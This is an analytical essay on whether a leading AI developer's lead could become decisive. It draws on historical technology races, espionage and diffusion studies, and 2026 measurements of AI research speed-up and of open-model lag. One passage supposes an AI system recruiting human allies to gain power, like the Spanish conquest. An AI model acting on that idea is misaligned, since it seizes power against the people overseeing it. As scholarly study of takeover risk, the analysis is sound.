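GCHQ kept the methods completely secret, but academics soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published Williamson's method in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found Cocks's in 1977 and published it the next year. GCHQ's lead was only two years for one method and about four for the other. Others could easily adopt the methods, because a competent programmer could work from the published papers. The lead also gave GCHQ little advantage, since it seems to have hardly used the methods on the slow computers of the time. Companies and academics later built much of the internet's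 security on these methods.

Leaks, espionage, copying and government intervention played no part in this. A follower can close a gap through its own research even when the leader's security is perfect, but this protects against a runaway leader only if the follower's research speeds up too. If both run 30 times faster than usual, the follower rediscovers in about seven weeks a secret that would normally take four years. If only the leader's research speeds up, the follower still needs four years, during which the leader makes 120 years of progress at the ordinary pace.

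Outsiders were also close to discovering Cocks's method themselves. A leader far enough ahead might find things nobody else was looking for, and those secrets would presumably last longer.

### Stealth aircraft

Some of the mathematics behind stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, was never secret. In 1962, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter from edges. The American air force had his work translated, and an engineer at the aircraft manufacturer Lockheed used it to design a plane that reflected very little radar. This led to the F-117, which entered service in 1983. The American government kept its existence secret until 1988. The Soviet Union had the theory first but never put a comparable aircraft into service.

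According to Gilli and Gilli, China obtained parts of an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and took about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also recruited foreign engineers and bought foreign engines and radars to study.

China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli think it was still clearly inferior. Its sides and rear were too visible to radar, and its flight software had problems. China spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 was not ready, and one had exploded in a ground test. At one point, Chinese engines in an older fighter reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 hours of flight, compared with every 400 for the Russian original.

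Copying did not save China much money or time on its J-20 fighter. Gilli and Gilli put the price of a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and that of an American F-22 at about $143 million. They describe this as a saving of 14% to 20%, but these prices imply 16% to 30%. Both planes took about 20 years from the start of the project to entry into service.

The American lead was valuable, since for decades no other country had an equivalent aircraft. It helped the United States win air campaigns quickly against countries such as Iraq, but did not give it power over Russia or China, which had nuclear weapons.

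### Have weapons become harder to copy?

Gilli and Gilli argue that this contrast between the Dreadnought and the F-22 reflects a general increase in the complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the later F-35 on 5.6 million. More parts can interfere with each other in more ways, and small errors can ruin the whole design. For example, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar.

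A follower can't use a stolen blueprint until its laboratories, factories and engineers are good enough. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not precise enough to make them. It later overcame this obstacle by buying suitable machines from a Japanese company.

More of the knowledge is also "tacit", meaning that people have it from experience and cannot write it all down. Much of it is spread across an organisation. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117, whereas more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, any one of whom could give a foreign government only a small part of what it needs. Even the original maker can lose such knowledge. When the United States wanted to make more of a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left. Relearning the process took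 ten years and more than $90 million.

Robert Farley, an expert on military technology, questioned whether comparing the Dreadnought with the F-22 was fair. He thought the Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies in a new way, while stealth required new research. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that the Dreadnought's turbines and aiming equipment were also new, and that the F-22 improved on earlier planes. They admitted that some kinds of invention are harder to copy than others, but thought the growth in complexity over a century mattered more.

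Farley also notes in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, through which a country can buy weapons it cannot copy. He adds that nonproliferation treaties exist because technical difficulty alone does not stop weapons from spreading. Expert testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, credited China's progress largely to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen. This is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's argument, because a follower can gain a lot from theft without catching up completely.

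A bigger problem is that the comparison covers only two pairs of countries. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, whereas the only combat aircraft China had experience building in the 1990s were based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. This must explain some of the difference in speed. The evidence also ends in early 2019. China has since built hundreds of J-20s and fitted them with Chinese engines, so it has overcome at least part of the difficulty.

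If, as they argue, copying an advanced design takes nearly as much engineering as inventing one, spies will save a follower little time. But their argument also supports Davidson's view that copying and inventing are similar work, which AI should speed up by similar amounts. The J-20 and the F-22 both took about 20 years to develop, so AI engineers ten times faster at designing a fighter might also be about ten times faster at copying one.

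Stealing model weights would avoid much of this difficulty, as if the Chinese hackers had downloaded working aircraft. But the experience needed to build the next model could be as hard to steal as the skills behind a jet engine. Bostrom expected this problem to grow with the size of the lead. He compared a follower to a racing cyclist too far behind the others to shelter from the wind. A follower's systems may be too outdated to make use of the leader's latest discoveries.

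### The cost of reorganising

An army gains little from even a perfect copy of a technology if it does not know how to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it well. Expensive innovations spread slowly, but rich countries can afford them. Even a rich country may fail to adopt innovations that require new training, careers and tactics, so the first country to adopt them successfully has a longer lead.

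Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. Britain had the first carriers at the end of the First World War, but the United States and Japan later learned to use them better. The Soviet Union knew what a carrier looked like and could have afforded several, but never built a comparable force. Suicide bombing is cheap, and newer armed groups adopted it, but older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, mostly did not.

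Gilli and Gilli have also disputed this theory. In an exchange published by the forum H-Diplo/ISSF, they tested it partly by the size of organisations, which Horowitz said was the wrong measure. The organisational change a technology requires is hard to measure in advance, so the theory is easier to apply to past cases than to future ones.

Reorganisation can slow the leader down too. Tirpitz had access to the right idea for years but rejected it because it threatened an arrangement that worked for him. If a government controlled the best AI, its generals and ministries might delay for similar reasons, and a rival with less to lose might reorganise first. An AI company could probably change its own research more easily than a ministry could reorganise, so such delays limit the military use of a lead more than the lead itself.

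### Did the gap between first and second shrink?

The table shows four of the cases above and the six US-Soviet military and space races that Bostrom used to estimate a leader's usual head start.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered cotton mill | Britain, 1771 | Germany, 1784 | about 13 years |
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 | about 3 years |
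| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |
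| Cocks's encryption method | GCHQ, 1973 | American academics, 1977 | about 4 years |
| Stealth fighter of the F-22's generation | United States, 2005 | China, 2017 | about 12 years |

Bostrom notes that the time countries take to acquire each other's technologies has shortened over thousands of years. China kept silk production to itself for more than two thousand years, and Europeans needed over a thousand years to learn how to make porcelain. These gaps kept shrinking from the time of Arkwright's cotton mill to that of the battleship Dreadnought, as railways, telegraphs and trained engineers became common.

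After that, there is no steady trend. The gaps between the superpowers fell from 49 months to one month between 1945 and 1961, but the gap of 60 months came later, and the 12-year gap for stealth fighters came later still. News of an invention now travels almost instantly, but the follower may need longer to master it. The shortest gaps are also poor evidence of fast copying. For example, the United States was already preparing its own satellite when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

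The length of several leads depends on which milestone is counted. The Soviet Union first tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, 36 months after the first American hydrogen bomb. But in August 1953, only nine months after the American test, it had tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. Similarly, the first American reached space one month after Yuri Gagarin but did not orbit the Earth. The first American to do so flew ten months after Gagarin.

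A gap of a few months could still be decisive in AI, even if takeoff lasted longer than the gap. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and very fast for the last three. The leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the fast phase. This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. The historical gaps cannot confirm this assumption, because the follower did learn something in nearly all of those races.

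The delay before a rival obtained a discovery shortened between 1771 and 1906, a period of well over a century. Schools, banks, newspapers and foreign ministries also changed during that time, and each generation of spies and engineers grew up with the latest technology. In none of the cases did research suddenly become 30 times as fast while the people who might steal or copy the results worked at their old pace. The cases support reasonable guesses about the ordinary delay, mostly between a few months and a dozen years, but not about how much it would shrink in a takeoff.

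### What famous cases leave out

Even as a guide to ordinary delays, the cases are a biased sample, because they include only secrets that eventually came out. If GCHQ had not disclosed its earlier work in 1997, academics would still appear to have invented public-key cryptography first. Other secret leads may remain unknown, so real gaps could be longer than the known ones.

The table also omits failures to copy. Every race in it has a second finisher, but many countries never finished. China became the third country to send a person into space in 2003, 42 years after the first two. If the follower in AI were an average country instead of a superpower, an estimate of its lag based on the superpower races would be much too low.

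However, writers choose these cases because secrecy mattered in them. Most new technologies spread without spies, through sales, publications and job changes, and an ordinary invention may reach competitors much faster than the atomic bomb did. Statistical studies of many inventions give better estimates of how often this happens.

A single case can still disprove a general rule. The atomic bomb shows that a four-year monopoly on a revolutionary weapon does not always bring domination. GCHQ's experience shows that perfect secrecy does not guarantee a long lead, and the J-20 shows that a country with the plans for a machine cannot always build it quickly. None of these cases shows that domination is impossible, because the rivals were never very far apart.

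One of Grace's readers proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example of a decisive advantage, arguing that a few hundred men had twice defeated millions. Others replied that European diseases had killed much of the population and that many local enemies of the two empires had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could also find human allies who expected to benefit. The Spanish were centuries ahead in steel, ships and guns because the two sides of the Atlantic had previously had almost no contact. Wheeled vehicles, for instance, were in use in Europe and Mesopotamia by about 3500 BC but reached the Americas only after Columbus.

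## Statistical studies of diffusion, secrecy and espionage

Economists have measured how long inventors keep ordinary inventions exclusive. They have also estimated how much a country gains by spying, how much theft hurts the victim and how much secrecy hurts the people who keep it.

### How long new technology stays secret

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used information from 100 American firms to study how quickly rivals learned about a firm's work. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

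A firm can only partly know what its competitors have found out. If some rivals learned a secret and kept quiet, the real delays were shorter than those reported. Knowing how a product works is also different from being able to make it.

Mansfield had already studied the second step with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), they examined 48 new products in a few industries, including chemicals, drugs and electronics. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as inventing it and took about 70% as long. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years. The sample is small, and imitation costs varied a lot between products.

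The 70% figure supports Davidson's view that copying and inventing are mostly the same work, so that AI would speed up both. But a follower also has to find out what to copy. Suppose a leader needs ten months to develop each new version of a product, the details take 12 months to leak, and the follower then needs seven months to imitate them. The follower is 19 months behind, or about two versions. If AI makes development and imitation ten times faster but the details still take 12 months to leak, the follower's lag falls to just under 13 months. But the leader now produces a version every month, so the follower is almost 13 versions behind.

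Published science spreads somewhat faster than technology. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures how long ideas take to spread through the American economy, using citations to scientific papers. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for the same companies' technology. Between universities, and between universities and firms, it averaged three years. These lags overstate how long the citing scientists took to learn of an idea, because they include the time needed to do and publish their own research. The difference between the science and technology lags is probably more reliable than the length of either. Scientists get credit for publishing first, but if an AI developer stops publishing, its ideas can no longer spread by this faster route.

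### Whether copying sped up with technology

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, studied 46 major products in the United States and measured how long the first seller of each had the market to itself. The average time before competitors began to enter fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

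Economic growth also sped up over this period, so this is a rough test of whether copying kept pace. By the doubling times Christiano uses, world output grew about 2.7 times as fast by 1975 as it had around 1900, while competitors arrived in just over a tenth of the time. If output growth is a fair stand-in for technological progress, the first seller's head start, measured in years of progress at the 1900 pace, fell from 33 to about nine. Copying sped up considerably more than progress did, the opposite of what Kokotajlo expects in a takeoff.

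The comparison has several weaknesses. World output also grows when the population does, and it is a crude measure of how fast American companies invented things. A competitor may know how to make a product but wait until the market is bigger or a patent expires. More firms could also afford to enter new markets in the 1970s than in 1900, which would shorten the interval even if secrets lasted as long as before.

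The delay also shortened slowly, from 33 years to 3.4 over about three-quarters of a century, or roughly 3% a year. At that rate, it would take more than a century to become 30 times shorter, and it would fall by about 9% during a three-year takeoff.

Studies of whole countries also find that technology now spreads faster. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn fitted a model to the use of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies sooner than older ones. The average depends somewhat on how it is estimated, and a 2008 draft of the paper put it at 47 years.

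Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that gaps between countries in their use of a typical technology shrank by about 4% a year, which halves a gap in 17 years. Gaps shrank three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925.

The 45-year average is much too long for a leading AI developer's nearest rival, because it covers poor countries as well as rich ones, and Comin and colleagues found that much the same countries ranked high in adoption every time. But adopting a technology is easier than copying it, because a country can use telephones without being able to make them. A country whose companies all pay for access to the leader's AI has adopted it, but may not know how to build it.

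### Why copying became faster

Several changes probably helped. Engineers moved between companies more easily and took their experience with them. Telephones, air travel and international conferences put specialists in touch. Universities trained many more people who could understand a competitor's product, and engineers wrote down more of what earlier generations had taught by demonstration.

Job changes spread AI research quickly, because a researcher can explain an important idea to a new employer in an afternoon. But if research became 30 times as fast, people would probably not change jobs 30 times as often. If AI systems did most of the research, as Kokotajlo expects, fewer people would know anything useful to a new employer.

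In 1900, a technical journal might take weeks to cross an ocean. Interested researchers around the world can now read a new AI paper on the day it appears, so faster communication cannot shorten this delay much further.

Followers have a better chance of catching up when the knowledge they need can be written down. A new training method may fit into a few pages of text or a few hundred lines of code, which makes it easier to pass on than the skills needed to build a jet engine. AI could also read the text and test the method much faster than people. That speed would help followers only after the leader had published the method or lost control of it.

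The reasons copying became faster in the past give only limited support to the idea that it would keep up in a takeoff. Labour markets, universities and libraries changed over decades, and faster AI research would not make them change faster. Copying would have to speed up for a new reason, most likely because the follower had good AI of its own.

### Japan's technical books

Japan removed an obstacle to copying technology in much less time than the century-long averages suggest. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) studied why Japan industrialised in the late nineteenth century when other countries outside the West did not. They argue that people first needed to be able to read about the new technology in their own language.

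A search of library catalogues for books in 33 major languages found that 84% of all technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who could read only Arabic had 71 to choose from. Japanese readers also had few technical books, and it was hard to translate more because Japanese had no words for many of the machines and processes.

The Japanese government paid for technical dictionaries and then for many translations. About 74% of the translators were government employees. By 1890, Japanese had more technical books than any other language except English and French. Japan had opened to free trade in 1858 and changed its government in 1868, but 80% of its exports were still raw materials and other primary products in 1883. The share of manufactured goods in its exports tripled between 1883 and 1896, then stayed at around 60% until the Second World War.

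Other reforms might explain this timing, so Juhász and colleagues also compared industries. They collected English manuals for each industry and measured how closely the wording resembled that of British patents from 1780 to 1852. Textile manuals shared many words with the patents and charcoal manuals shared few, so textile makers had much more to gain from reading about British inventions. This measure does not depend on which books Japan chose to translate, so it would not be biased if translators favoured industries that were already growing.

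In Japan, industries with more to gain grew faster. If an industry had one standard deviation more to gain (a typical difference between industries), its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points faster. The pattern appeared only after Japan had its technical books. There was a weaker pattern in regions that spoke English, French, German or Italian, but on average none in other regions.

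Japan is a single case, and its government was unusually determined to adopt Western technology in other ways as well. Juhász and colleagues say that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary for industrialisation but was not sufficient. Still, their results make it plausible that the main delay was in absorbing the technology. The British patents were decades old by the time Japanese manufacturers could use them.

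The results also suggest that a follower can shorten this delay quickly, in Japan's case within about 15 years. AI can already translate a manual in seconds and explain the unfamiliar parts, but understanding foreign technical writing is mostly no longer an obstacle in AI research, since Chinese and American researchers read each other's papers. A follower would gain more from AI that could supply what the papers leave out.

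### What East Germany gained by spying

East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the scientific and technical information it received from informants in the West. Most of the database survived the end of the state, so researchers can study a whole espionage programme, including the parts that never reached the courts or the press. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) analyses its 189,725 entries, which came from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Half of the informants delivered four items or fewer, while the most productive one, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington, delivered 5,344.

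Glitz and Meyersson used each entry's keywords, such as "microelectronics" or "metallurgy", to assign the information to 16 branches of industry. They then looked at total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. West German industry was far more productive in most branches. Glitz and Meyersson asked whether the gap shrank more after a branch had received a lot of stolen information.

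They related the information that a branch received over three years to the change in its productivity gap over the next three. They controlled for lasting differences between branches, events that affected all of East German industry in a given year, how far behind the branch was at the start, and patent applications, which stand in for each country's own research. An extra 1.4 items of information per million euros of output, a typical difference in the data, reduced the gap by about 6.9 percentage points.

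Spies may have concentrated on industries that the government already expected to catch up or fall behind. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson counted only information from informants who had been active since the start of the period, because East Germany could not have placed them in response to later events. They also used the sudden loss of informants, which changed the supply of information for reasons that probably had little to do with how an industry was doing. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information was also unrelated to the productivity gap between West Germany and other developed countries, so the spies were not simply targeting industries in which West Germany was pulling ahead or falling behind.

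In their published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version of the paper puts West German productivity in 1989 at an average of 2.9 times the East German level. Based on that figure, East German productivity was about 35% of the West German level and would have been about 30% without the spying.

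This is a small gain for one of the most thorough espionage programmes on record. More than 100,000 of the items concerned computers and electronics, yet West Germany was still about five times as productive in that sector in 1989. Central planning and a trade embargo made it hard for East Germany to use what it stole, so a better-run follower might have gained more. The size of the productivity gap is uncertain because it depends on how economists convert East German prices into Western ones.

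Some findings suggest that stealing AI would bring a larger return. Relatively few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit, and a file of model weights would be a single, extremely valuable item. The benefit was also greatest in branches that were already close to the West German level, and a follower six months behind in AI would be much closer to the leader than most East German factories were to theirs. But Glitz and Meyersson also found that spying tended to replace East Germany's own research. A follower that relied on stolen models could similarly neglect the skills it needs to build the next one.

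The database also shows how long espionage can take even with informants already in place. In November 1986, the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the intelligence service for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Material that partly met the request arrived 18 to 22 months later, in May, June and September 1988.

### What theft does to the victim

Theft can also reduce a lead by weakening the leader. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) collects 164 cases of attempted economic espionage against American firms, mostly from court records and government announcements. About four in five were meant to benefit China, and semiconductor companies were the most frequent targets. The spies succeeded in 126 cases.

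After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending both fell by roughly 40% within five years relative to other firms in its industry. Firms in the 38 failed cases suffered no such loss, which is persuasive evidence that spies were not just choosing firms about to decline anyway. But as Kao and Tadepalli acknowledge, a firm with weak security might be both easier to rob and worse run.

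They also found that American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over ten years, while world exports in those industries fell by 10%. They found no evidence that China had gained a larger share of the world market. These results are less certain than those for individual firms, partly because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spies had failed. If the results are right, a theft can hurt the victim much more than it helps the thief.

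Firms lost the most revenue in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because a stolen secret matters less in a fast-moving industry, where it will soon be out of date, though they admit that other explanations also fit. If they are right, thefts would do even less to hold back an AI developer during a takeoff, when a discovery might be obsolete within weeks. A government-funded developer would also have less revenue to lose.

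Victims changed surprisingly little. They did not work less with foreign inventors, hire fewer Chinese science and engineering graduates, or leave the Chinese market. Companies may therefore be worse at hoarding knowledge than people assume in arguments about a secretive leader, even when they have good reason to try. But the sample contains only thefts that somebody discovered and reported, so it may leave out the companies that guard their secrets best, where spies rarely get in, and the most skilful spies, whom nobody has noticed.

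### What secrecy costs the people who keep it

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered secrecy for more than 11,000 patent applications to keep enemies from learning from them. The inventors could not disclose their work or receive a patent until the government lifted the orders, and it lifted most of them together at the end of the war.

Gross (2023), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, found that the affected firms moved their patenting away from the fields in which they had received these orders. The effect lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the war. The orders also made it harder to bring the inventions to market, and fewer inventors built on them. However, the orders do seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view.

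This supports Christiano's objection that hoarding slows the hoarder. The leading country might keep a larger share of its discoveries secret but end up making fewer of them. However, the patent office imposed secrecy on firms that would have preferred to sell their inventions. An AI developer that hides a training method can still use it to improve its own models, so it keeps much of the benefit that these firms lost. The secrecy would mainly hurt researchers elsewhere in the country, who could not build on the method.

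### The lead that measured delays imply

These studies provide a value for D in the formula s × p × D / r, where D is the ordinary delay before a rival has the leader's discovery. Mansfield's figure of about one year is a low estimate, because the rival still has to turn the information into something that works. Agarwal and Gort's figure of 3.4 years is a high estimate, because it includes the time a competitor spends preparing to sell a product. A rival AI developer could start using a discovery in its own research much sooner.

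The table assumes that the leader's extra hoarded share of progress, p, is a tenth.

| Research speed-up (s) | Copying speed-up (r) | Lead in progress if D is 1 year | Lead in progress if D is 3.4 years | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 year | 0.34 year | 5 weeks to 4 months |
| 10 | 1 | 1 year | 3.4 years | 5 weeks to 4 months |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 year | 0.34 year | 4 to 12 days |
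| 100 | 1 | 10 years | 34 years | 5 weeks to 4 months |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 year | 0.34 year | 9 to 30 hours |

Only one entry reaches Kokotajlo's threshold of 30 years of progress, and it combines the fastest research with the longest delay and no improvement in copying. The hoard would take 3.4 years to reach that size, and by then research at 100 times the usual pace would have produced 340 years of progress. If the takeoff ended after one year, the leader would be ten years of progress ahead whether D was one year or 3.4, because none of its new secrets would have escaped yet. The uncertainty about D therefore matters less in a short takeoff than the leader's share of progress does.

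Followers could shrink the lead substantially without matching the leader's acceleration. If research ran 100 times faster and copying only ten times faster, the lead would settle at between 1 and 3.4 years of progress, a tenth of what it would be if copying had not sped up.

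## The measured gap between leading and following AI developers

Outsiders can measure how far one AI developer trails another by giving their models the same tests and using the release dates to work out how long the follower took to match the leader. This is more direct than in other industries, where economists have to infer the lag from surveys, patents and sales.

### How fast the best models improve

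No single test can track AI progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later ones pass nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines more than fifty tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates how hard each test is from the results of models that took several tests, so it can compare models that have no test in common. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends.

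According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and has risen by about 15 a year since then, an acceleration of roughly 90%. In a later analysis, Epoch AI started the faster period in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and found a steady rise of 14 points a year from then on. Epoch AI also found that two straight lines predicted the scores better than a curve that keeps getting steeper, so the acceleration looks more like the effect of one new method than of research that continually speeds itself up.

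The newest scores are a little above this trend. The best model in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 174. That is 24 points more than GPT-5 scored 15 months earlier, or about 19 points a year. Much of the excess over the trend comes from a single jump in November that may not be repeated.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" was about two seconds for the best model of 2019 and about 17 hours in April 2026. Since 2023 it has doubled roughly every 129 days, or about sevenfold a year. However, METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that the abilities most useful for AI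 research were also becoming harder to measure.

Models do less well on ordinary work than these trends imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real research tasks are much messier than METR's. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch's own work to six models, including the two with the highest index scores. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

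These results give more reason to doubt how much a lead is worth than how long it is, because the leader and the follower are scored on the same tests.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In Grace's 2014 example, Google's search engine was almost no help in improving the search engine itself. AI developers now get far more help from their products.

Anthropic has divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and rates how much of each its AI, Claude, does. Claude "leads" a task if it takes a general request, does most of the work and leaves a person to approve the result. According to Anthropic's figures, which Globaia reproduces, Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, but did none of it entirely by itself. Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings, which exactly matched those of its staff 59% of the time. Two staff members rating the same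 task matched each other only 35% of the time.

AI's share of the work does not directly measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would run about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be greater because AI also helps with tasks it does not lead.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect from the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculated that this made each researcher more than twice as productive, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if the calculation is right, researchers who produce twice as much do not necessarily improve the models twice as fast, because they may have to wait for chips or experimental results.

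In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

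In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR's staff. They had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

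The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. If Anthropic was behind the best developers in 2025, some of its later progress was only catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the tests, 1.4 is too low.

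METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute (the amount of computation used to train models) was not the cause. From those figures, the AI Futures Project calculates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a much larger figure from Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model, who said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The figures may differ because the employees overestimated their gains, or because the work that AI does not speed up now takes most of the time.

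METR's figure covers one developer and well-specified tasks, and outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because Anthropic removed it from the published version. The figure also cannot distinguish a single jump from the start of a feedback loop. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

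A research speed-up s of about 2 is far below the 30 or 100 in the earlier examples. At that speed, a follower's six-month lag equals about a year of progress at the old rate.

### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure the gap with open-weight models, because anyone can run them. They take a new open-weight model, look for the first closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) that scored at least as well, and count the months between the two releases. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025, using the Epoch index. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

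The lag varies with the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

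Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best American models when AISI and its American counterpart tested it. One of their tests used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far a model could get towards exploiting each one. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% on this test and that Kimi K3 could not manage the hardest levels.

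By late November, the lag appeared to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch estimate that GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and warns that the gap for Chinese models could reach nine months. Bloomberg Intelligence had concluded nearly the opposite in early October. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports its finding that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench tests, compared with 15% earlier in the year.

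The estimate in months is more useful here than the scores. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, but that 2.3-point gap could represent a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how quickly scores were rising. Bloomberg Intelligence's result also depends heavily on one model, since only three of the top 15 were Chinese. On a broader index from Artificial Analysis, the leading American model had 65 points in November and the leading Chinese one had 47.

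### Why the lag of open models is only a stand-in

The leader's nearest rival is usually another company with closed models. Between March 2023 and November 2026, the developer with the highest score on Epoch's index changed 12 times, or about once every four months. It is hard to turn such a frequently changing lead into domination. If the relevant contest is between the United States and China, however, the lag of Chinese models is a better guide to the size of the lead, because the top two American companies are on the same side.

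Most measurements also start from the day the follower releases a model, when the gap looks smallest. The follower's next release may be months away, and the leader keeps improving until then. A follower can match a recent model and still be far behind the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already had 60.

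The larger problem is that outsiders can test only the models they can access. In 2026 Anthropic built at least three models that it used internally but did not release, and finished training them between July and October. Suppose the leader uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, while the follower releases its models immediately. A public lag of four months then means a real lag of seven. If the follower also waits three months, the real lag is four months, the same as the public one.

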